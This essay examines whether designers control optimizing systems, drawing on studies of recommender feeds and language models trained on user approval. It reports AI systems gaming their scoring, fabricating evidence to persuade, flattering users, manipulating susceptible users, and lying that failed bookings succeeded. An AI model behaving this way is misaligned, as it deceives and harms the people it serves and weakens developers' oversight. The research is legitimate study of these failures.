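Language models can write posts as well as rank them, and a firm can tune them on an audience's approval. This can lead to flattery, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

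In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with explicit instructions to remain truthful. Another model played 20 different audience members, who compared two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In the more successful of two training methods, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

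The table shows how often each model beat its untrained self after this training, and how often another AI model judged its texts misleading.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
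| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model, writing about a bombing in Pakistan, raised the number of dead from "at least 78" to 80. Another described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is accurate for Qwen, but it represents a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, Qwen made only about four more misleading pitches and had almost no gain in wins, so the result barely fits the idea that models trade honesty for success. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and less misleading, which a simple trade-off would not predict.

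El and Zou also tested a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Training again increased populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches, but on average it did not change disinformation in the election task. The gains in popularity seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is less clear whether people would reward the falsehoods, because, as El and Zou point out, real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise claims they know to be false.

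*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up but not a strict replication, found much larger effects. Models acted as prosecutors in old London criminal trials, arguing for conviction before a juror played by another model. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had made something up. They rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it raised the juror's belief in guilt. Against an initially sceptical juror, the smallest model's average effect on that belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not in the training.

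Wei and colleagues then looked at 8,800 arguments to see which tactics were associated with a more convinced juror. Misrepresentation, false information and logical argument were among the strongest. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever worked and was easiest to find. Combining a penalty for dishonest tactics with guidance on honest ones gave the best compromise between persuasion and honesty.

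### Was the instruction bad, or was control lost?

Some people say that if a system maximises exactly what its designers told it to, the designers were in control all along and gave a bad instruction. Gorman and Armstrong take this view of software that counts clicks as success even when people are clicking because they can't find what they want. They call this the designer's mistake, because the algorithm "was merely following the instructions". This description makes clear who has to act and avoids suggesting that the software rebelled.

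Others say that control means getting the intended result, so people can lack control even when software follows its instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because the disruption AI causes may be enough.

Which description fits better depends on whether the designers know of a better instruction. A team can reduce random errors by measuring better, limit very large errors with a cap, and penalize hostility if it can detect it. In these cases, the first side is right that the team needs to change the instruction. If the team cannot measure community well-being at all, it controls the system's settings but not the result, and the second side's description fits better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem strengthens the second side's case wherever its conditions hold, because then no fixed target that leaves something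 out will do.

Language models complicate the argument because designers can give them an instruction and a separate measure of success. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful but trained with rewards for popularity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets up a similar conflict. A customer service model was told to send every customer a link for rating its performance, but it could get better ratings by disobeying and sending the link less often to angry customers. Every leading model tested exploited flaws like this at least sometimes in most of eight settings. In four pairs of open models, training in reasoning by trial and error raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular flaw reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

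In such cases the system both disobeyed its designers and followed a flawed target. A ranker that sorts by a weighted sum is a simpler case, because it has no written request for good conversation to ignore.

### The right target and the wrong lesson

A learned system can also pursue something other than its written objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, but ignored the coin and went to the end.

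The designers had written the right objective, but the agent learned a different goal that earned full reward in training and failed only when conditions changed. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this kind of failure from those caused by a flawed objective. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, but varying the coin's position across training levels would have exposed the difference between the agent's goal and the designers' objective.

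Engineers can often tell the two faults apart by checking whether the system meets its written objective. If replies go up while conversation gets worse, the target is flawed. If replies fall while the system skilfully brings about something else, it has learned the wrong goal. If its scores are simply wrong, as with the bugs LinkedIn found, it is malfunctioning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a flawed target and a wrongly learned goal can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the other.

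An ordinary feed is less prone to this fault, because people write the formula and the system learns only the predictions. But suppose posts with question marks used to attract replies, and the model learned to rely on question marks. If authors then add them to everything, the model may keep ranking their posts highly after the replies have stopped, until new data corrects it. A system that learns a whole strategy for keeping people on the site, like the one Russell describes, could repeat the coin agent's failure more fully.

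The coin agent had the right instruction but did something else, so this is a failure of control by either side's standard, even though the only consequence was a missed coin.

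## Do ranking systems change the people they serve?

A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by becoming better at finding posts that people already like, or by changing people so that they click more, or more predictably. Stuart Russell thinks social media algorithms have changed people in this way. Some learning systems do this in simulations, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to a feed. Field studies have mostly found small effects on people's opinions, but hardly any tested the mechanism Russell proposes.

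### What the system would need

Suppose a feed shows one post per visit. One viewer clicks on helpful posts 30% of the time, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on provoking posts 20% of the time at first, but each one she sees raises that figure by 5 percentage points, up to 60%.

A one-step ranker picks the post most likely to get a click on the current visit, so it always shows the user helpful posts and can expect 3 clicks in ten visits. A system that showed her provoking posts on all ten visits could expect 4.2. Its total would be lower at first, equal after five visits and higher after that, because seeing provoking posts would make her more likely to click on them.

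Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error over sequences of actions, can find strategies like this. It maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, the system is a one-step ranker. Over ten visits, provoking posts become the better choice for this viewer once γ passes about 0.7.

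A system that optimizes for later clicks can learn this strategy only if the change shows up in its data. The one-step ranker never shows this viewer a provoking post, so its log contains no sign that her clicks would rise. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, calls such feedback "self-censoring". If a system underrates someone's interest in a category, it seldom shows her that category and so collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The strategy also requires freedom to act, and a rule that allowed only one provoking post in ten visits would make it impossible.

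Some deployed systems now partly meet these conditions. *RecoMind* (2025) offers firms a way to move to reinforcement learning, which it describes as costly and risky, and its own method looks ahead only to the end of a session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that it is hard to train a ranker directly on whether users come back. Its method relies on signals that arrive sooner, including whether a user goes down a "rabbit hole" from one item to the next. In live tests, this raised both engagement and retention. Retention could have risen because the feed suited users better or because the users had changed.

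A system can also make people more predictable without looking ahead. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) cites an experiment in which people using software that suggests the next word in a message wrote more briefly, more predictably and less colourfully. The experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence for Russell's prediction, though it doesn't show that people kept writing that way once the suggestions stopped.

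### Short-sighted systems that plan ahead anyway

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that avoiding the danger by building systems that don't look ahead is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. They call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its score.

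One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point next time. A program that maximizes only its present reward should therefore defect every time and average −0.5, although constant cooperation would average 0. Ordinary training produced programs that defected, as intended.

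Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so they spread. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although the reward was unchanged and each program still optimized only for the present. Even without the outer layer, one learning method went wrong in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

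Cooperation is harmless in this game. In a feed, the equivalent would be giving up a click today to have a more profitable user tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a simulated news site, where the recommender only had to predict which article a user would click. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users who like the top article visit more often while others drift away. The outer layer made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

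The researchers built the simulated users to change under any recommender. But the experiment shows that a second layer of selection can increase the change without anyone asking for it, and that a feed's users can become more predictable as a group merely because the unpredictable ones have left.

Instagram's automatic search for ranking weights is a kind of outer layer. If each user stays with one version for long enough, the search could favour weights that make people easier to please. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving programs between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier effects. That worked well in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

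### Showing people the other side

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems designed to look ahead. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect people's preferences. This definition separates a system that changes people by accident from one whose behaviour depends on changing them.

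Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The simulation assumed that when partisans see articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

A system might use this to get more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push her to the limit, showing her those first and then 22 left-wing ones would bring about 17.

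The system learned much the same strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing what they liked, mostly showed right-wing content in the second quarter, and showed left-wing content from then on. It swapped the two sides for right-wing users and left the centrist alone, since it could not gain from changing him. It also used the strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

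A crude rule did about as well. It recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when other strategies were nearly as good. But the comparison also suggests that a firm might give up little by ruling manipulation out.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about partisans. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from research in which people who saw a lot of opposing content became more polarised, and they say their version is greatly simplified. If opposing articles made people more moderate, this strategy would lose clicks. The simulated users are also passive, whereas Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who adjust how much they engage with recommended content, and finds conditions under which the recommendations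 eventually stop having any direct effect on their opinions.

### Tastes that suit the feed

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to catch the problem before a firm launches a system. They represent a user's tastes as a direction, u, and each item as a direction, x. An item's value to the user is uᵀx, which is high when the two directions are similar. A recommender can therefore raise its score by choosing items that better match the user's tastes or by changing those tastes.

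They assumed that people drift towards tastes the feed is likely to satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. They also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a system would benefit from steering people towards those tastes. They judged each system's recommendations by three standards: the tastes users developed along the way, the tastes they had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

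| Value of the recommendations by | One-step | Long-run | One-step with penalty | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scored best on the standard that firms normally use and worst on the other two. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting tastes. The one-step system moved people in the same direction, but not as far.

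The penalised systems lose points for recommendations that score badly by the second and third standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight. The penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%, which few firms would consider slight, though this left it only about 8% below the ordinary one-step ranker.

A real firm can't observe tastes, so it would have to estimate them from clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated histories to do this. Its estimates ranked the long-run systems correctly but overrated the one without a penalty, scoring it 1.28 by people's starting tastes when the true figure was −0.08. The method also assumes that the designers know how tastes turn into choices. The simulation gave the system an incentive to manipulate people, and the researchers say that not every real setting will.

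### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Changing people takes time, and a system may not need to do it if it can recognise someone who is already susceptible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In some conversations the user wanted support for a harmful habit, and in others they wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed.

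At first, every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through, despite its initial safety training.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic. Only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded proper advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and advise everyone else properly. It told them apart by clues in their background, such as signs that someone depended heavily on the chatbot, even when the background did not call anyone gullible.

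On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler tricks. In the booking task, for example, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling.

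These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show that a system can change people over months. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to add much harm. Williams and colleagues also used simulated users, because using real ones would have meant repeatedly deploying a model that might be getting more dangerous, which would have been expensive and raised ethical problems.

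Later work fills some of these gaps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people change their beliefs or decisions, because the tactics might not work. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants. Users can also influence models. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a few malicious users can spread false information to everyone else just by rating a model's answers, if its developer trains it on those ratings.

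### Audits and experiments on real feeds

Researchers have often audited YouTube to see whether its recommendations lead people to extreme videos, with differing results. The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found in *YouTube's Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers* that viewers who watched a little Fox News or MSNBC got more and more videos with the same slant. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Some of their bots copied the viewing of real people, while others started from the same history and then followed the recommendations. The second group watched less partisan content than the first, especially when the history was heavily partisan.

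Both findings can be right. A system may give Fox News viewers more of the same and still recommend videos that are less partisan than what they would have chosen on their own. Hosseinmardi's team also found that if a partisan viewer switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. They concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, viewing has mostly reflected what people want.

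Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. But in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even a little amplification can do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's.

Bots have no opinions to change, so these audits can show what YouTube recommends but not how it affects people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 participants used a copy of the site whose recommendations the researchers could slant. The slanted recommendations substantially changed what people watched but barely moved their views on policy, according to an earlier version of the paper. However, people watched for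 an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, which is too short to test a strategy that takes months to work.

Some longer studies have found little effect too. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) tracked two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Meta and academic researchers removed untrustworthy sources from people's live feeds around the 2020 election, and beliefs did not measurably shift. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), a misinformation researcher warned that platforms may use the result to exonerate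 themselves.

Some experiments have found effects. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. The seven-week experiment on X also found a shift in political attitudes.

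Together, the studies make it unlikely that feeds quickly and greatly change most people's political views. They provide much less evidence about Russell's claim, because someone could develop a lasting appetite for quarrels, and become very easy to predict, without changing her mind about any policy. Averages can also hide large changes in a minority. If a feed moved 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else, the average would move by one point, a change too small for many experiments to detect.

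### Changing what people post

A feed can also change what its readers see by influencing what people post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, argues that research on persuasion has neglected this effect. Ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people whose own beliefs the ranking did not change. Clementson thinks this explains how ranking can cause serious harm even when evidence of persuasion is weak or mixed.

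Narayanan's warning that experiments miss harms shared by both groups therefore applies to comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose 10% of all posts are provoking, and ranking doubles their share of what people see. Ranked users see 20% and chronological users 10%. Authors notice that provoking posts do well and write more of them, and after a year 20% of all posts are provoking. Ranked users now see 40% and chronological users 20%. An experiment run then would find a difference of 20 percentage points, although the share ranked users see is 30 points higher than it would have been if the platform had never ranked anything.

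Clementson's piece argues for an effect without measuring it, but the European parties that adapted to Facebook's 2018 change give it some support. That evidence comes from the parties' own accounts, and they had other reasons to change between elections. It would also be hard to separate the influence of ranking from that of the people who post. *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a platform's algorithm and its trusted creators as two different layers of influence. On Clementson's account, the algorithm helps determine which creators succeed.

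### Losing the standard of comparison

Designers usually learn about problems with a feed from its users, who click less, complain or say in surveys that they dislike what they see. If the feed changes what users like, these signals become less reliable.

Suppose the team behind the two-post feed asks viewers whether they want more posts like the provoking Post B. In January, 20% say yes. The team changes nothing, and a year later 50% say yes. The feed now looks better by both clicks and surveys, even though most of the January viewers would have disliked it. If the team had been planning to lower the reply weight, it would probably drop the idea. Measuring more often would not help, because the measurements are accurate and the viewers' preferences have changed.

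*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system appears to serve people's wishes while shaping those wishes to suit its own objective. The paper supports personalisation but lists this among the risks.

Judging the feed by what people wanted before they used it would serve them badly when they have changed for good reasons, such as hearing a better argument. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics of her own accord, while the system keeps recommending what she used to like. Asking people whether they are glad to have changed doesn't solve the problem either, because they judge by their new tastes. Designers would need a view about which changes are legitimate, and they can't get one from click data.

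Firms can at least find out how much of the change is due to the feed by comparing its users with similar people who never had it. The problem is partly one of opacity, because a firm without such a comparison group may not see that its feed is changing its users, and may sincerely believe that it is giving them what they want.

### Evidence that is still missing

Nobody outside the firms can say how far ahead most large feeds optimize. Even a published formula doesn't settle this, because the experiments used to set its weights may run for weeks. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition to a real feed, an auditor would have to look for recommendations that sacrifice likely immediate clicks, then determine whether the system would still make them if users never changed.

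A firm could directly test the claim that users become more predictable. It would stop updating one prediction model and check whether the model's errors shrink for people who have had the ranked feed for years but not for a randomly chosen group who haven't. The model must stay fixed because one that keeps learning will improve even if people stay the same. The test would also have to include people who quit, because otherwise a feed that drove away its least predictable users would seem to have made the rest more predictable.

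Twitter left 1% of its users without ranking, which made it possible to test whether the tastes of ranked and unranked users grew apart. Huszár and colleagues instead used this group to study the reach of politicians' tweets. Outsiders can now run smaller experiments of this kind. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants used experimental feeds on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks. That is far longer than 23 minutes, but still short for a change that might take years.

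## Can designers correct the outcome once they see it?

The three views predict different outcomes after a firm sees a bad result. If opacity was the only problem, the firm should fix the system quickly, and the fix should last. If the firm has lost control, its attempts to fix the system will fail or the problem will come back. If it chose or tolerated the result, it will leave a working fix unused or soon withdraw it. Firms and outside researchers have made enough corrections to test these predictions.

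### Four measures of a correction

Correctability is how far, how fast and at what cost designers can change an outcome once they have seen it. Four measures cover the speed and the extent:

- time to notice, from the first harm until someone who can change the design knows about it
- time to change, from then until the repair reaches users
- share removed, the part of the unwanted effect that the repair takes away
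- what remains, meaning whatever persists, comes back or appears as a side effect

The third measure needs a standard of comparison:

share removed = (level before − level after) / (level before − level without the system)

Suppose quarrels make up 25% of the two-post feed and would make up 5% of a chronological one, so the system adds 20 percentage points. The team lowers the reply weight, and quarrels fall to 10%. This removes 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the system's effect. Researchers seldom know what the level would be without the system, so they usually report the fall relative to the starting level, which here is 15/25, or 60%. If authors then find new ways to provoke people and quarrels climb back to 20%, the remaining reduction is only a quarter of the effect.

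The downside of correcting a feed is usually lost engagement. This matters most when outsiders are trying to work out whether a firm can't fix its feed or doesn't want to.

### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model accidentally made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI undid it within a week. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update went wrong.

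OpenAI tunes a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and training it to produce the kind that score well. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a feed's formula shape the feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

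Giving user ratings too much weight can favor flattering answers over honest ones. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins if only the main signal counts, but loses once user ratings get more than half the weight of the main signal.

OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

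OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new model did well on automatic tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded, so flattery would have improved the result. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because the user trial had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision.

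The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

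This case fits the opacity view well, because OpenAI acted within hours of understanding the problem. But this was also the easiest kind of correction, since OpenAI could return to an earlier, better version. Doing so removed only what the update had added, and it could not undo the effects of advice that users had already followed. OpenAI published no figures for how much either version flattered people.

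OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deception. But later models still have the underlying fault. In the 2026 tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, every leading model sometimes exploited flaws in how it was scored. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy objective, and a system rewarded for satisfaction months later could increase its reward by changing what satisfies people.

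### YouTube's partial relapse

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by claiming that the earth is flat. People could still find these videos on YouTube by searching or subscribing.

To recognise such videos, YouTube first had outside evaluators judge samples, with up to nine opinions on each video, and asked doctors about medical claims. It then trained models on these judgments and applied them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube thus used one opaque model to correct another, without having to explain why its recommender had favoured these videos.

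By the end of the year, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports that Americans' watch time for these videos fell by an average of 70%, counting only views that came from recommendations of channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January.

An independent study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), estimated how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos beside videos from news and other information channels from October 2018 to February 2020. The rate rose sharply at the end of 2018, fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached a low of 3% in early June, a little over four months after YouTube's announcement. It then rose again, and by February 2020 the rate, adjusted for the popularity of the video being watched, was only 40% lower than at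 the time of the announcement.

The 70% and 40% figures can both be right, because they cover different months and measure different things. If YouTube recommended such videos 40% less often and each recommendation led to half as much viewing, watch time would fall by 70%, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The reason the videos came back is less clear. Their makers may have learned to evade the new models, or YouTube may have reduced its effort. There is some evidence that people adapted. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. People shared fewer and fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending. But on Reddit they shared more videos from conspiracy-minded channels in general, which suggests that less blatant videos were replacing them.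 The return of the videos supports the loss-of-control view if YouTube was trying as hard in February 2020 as in June 2019, but fits the third view better if it had relaxed its effort.

### Calmer feeds and slightly calmer people

Outsiders can change what people see in their own browsers to test a fix that a platform has not made. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the work in 2025. They asked whether hostile political posts cause affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

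The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a server before displaying them. A language model on the server checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten of all the posts people saw. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

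The first treatment cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. The day after it ended, people who had received it rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second treatment raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees colder. The two effects were about the same size even though the first treatment changed exposure far more, but both estimates are too imprecise for a close comparison. People also felt less angry and less sad while using the calmer feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the day after the treatment ended.

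The changes had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Two alternatives reordered posts. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The last added news from 95 credible sources.

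Averaged over all five versions, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. The researchers' combined index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. It fell by a little over 0.04 in the two most effective versions, one that added news and one that moved outrage down and curiosity up.

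Engagement barely changed. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X had not been maximizing the time its users spent there. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not detectably change.

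Such small effects could mean that designers can do little, or equally that feeds cause little polarisation, leaving little for a repair to remove. Telling which is true requires knowing the level of polarisation without ranking, a figure missing from most calculations of the share removed. The experiments also could not change social media on people's phones, where most use takes place, or what people gain by posting. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made the same changes for everyone, but nobody has yet tried this.

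### Emergency measures on Facebook

Around the US election of November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the measures' effect from data on views of more than a thousand news sources. Between 3 November and 8 March, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% below its usual level.

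The measures also interfered with an experiment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). One hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, was that this would reduce polarisation over political issues. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. But they saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and their attitudes did not detectably change. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

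That makes ranking appear to protect against misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues object that Facebook changed the ranked feed with emergency measures partway through the comparison, and that the published study did not report this. They think these measures may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

Their own figure allows a rough estimate of how much. The measures overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on those days, they lowered the average for the whole experiment by about 13%. Without the measures, the ranked feed would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This estimate is shaky, since the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the start dates of most of the 63 changes are not public. But it suggests that Facebook's ordinary ranking still showed less untrustworthy content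 than a chronological feed, and that its emergency ranking showed even less.

Facebook could also have gone further. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment that cut exposure to such sources by about 70% on both platforms. The cut did not measurably shift beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of this content. Facebook therefore had an effective way to limit what people saw, but using it may not have corrected their beliefs.

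Facebook later withdrew the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees say it did so for the sake of growth. Anthony Paik, a co-author, said in a statement published by University College Dublin that social media companies can reduce misinformation but "may not have financial incentives to do so".

A firm that turns a working emergency fix on and then off has not lost control of its feed, and it can hardly say that it did not know what to do. It may have innocent reasons for ending the fix, such as the risk of holding back honest publishers along with dishonest ones.

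### Turning X's ranking on and off

Experiments so far provide little evidence about which effects of a ranking system last after it stops. The best evidence comes from a seven-week study on X in 2023, which found that the ranked feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*).

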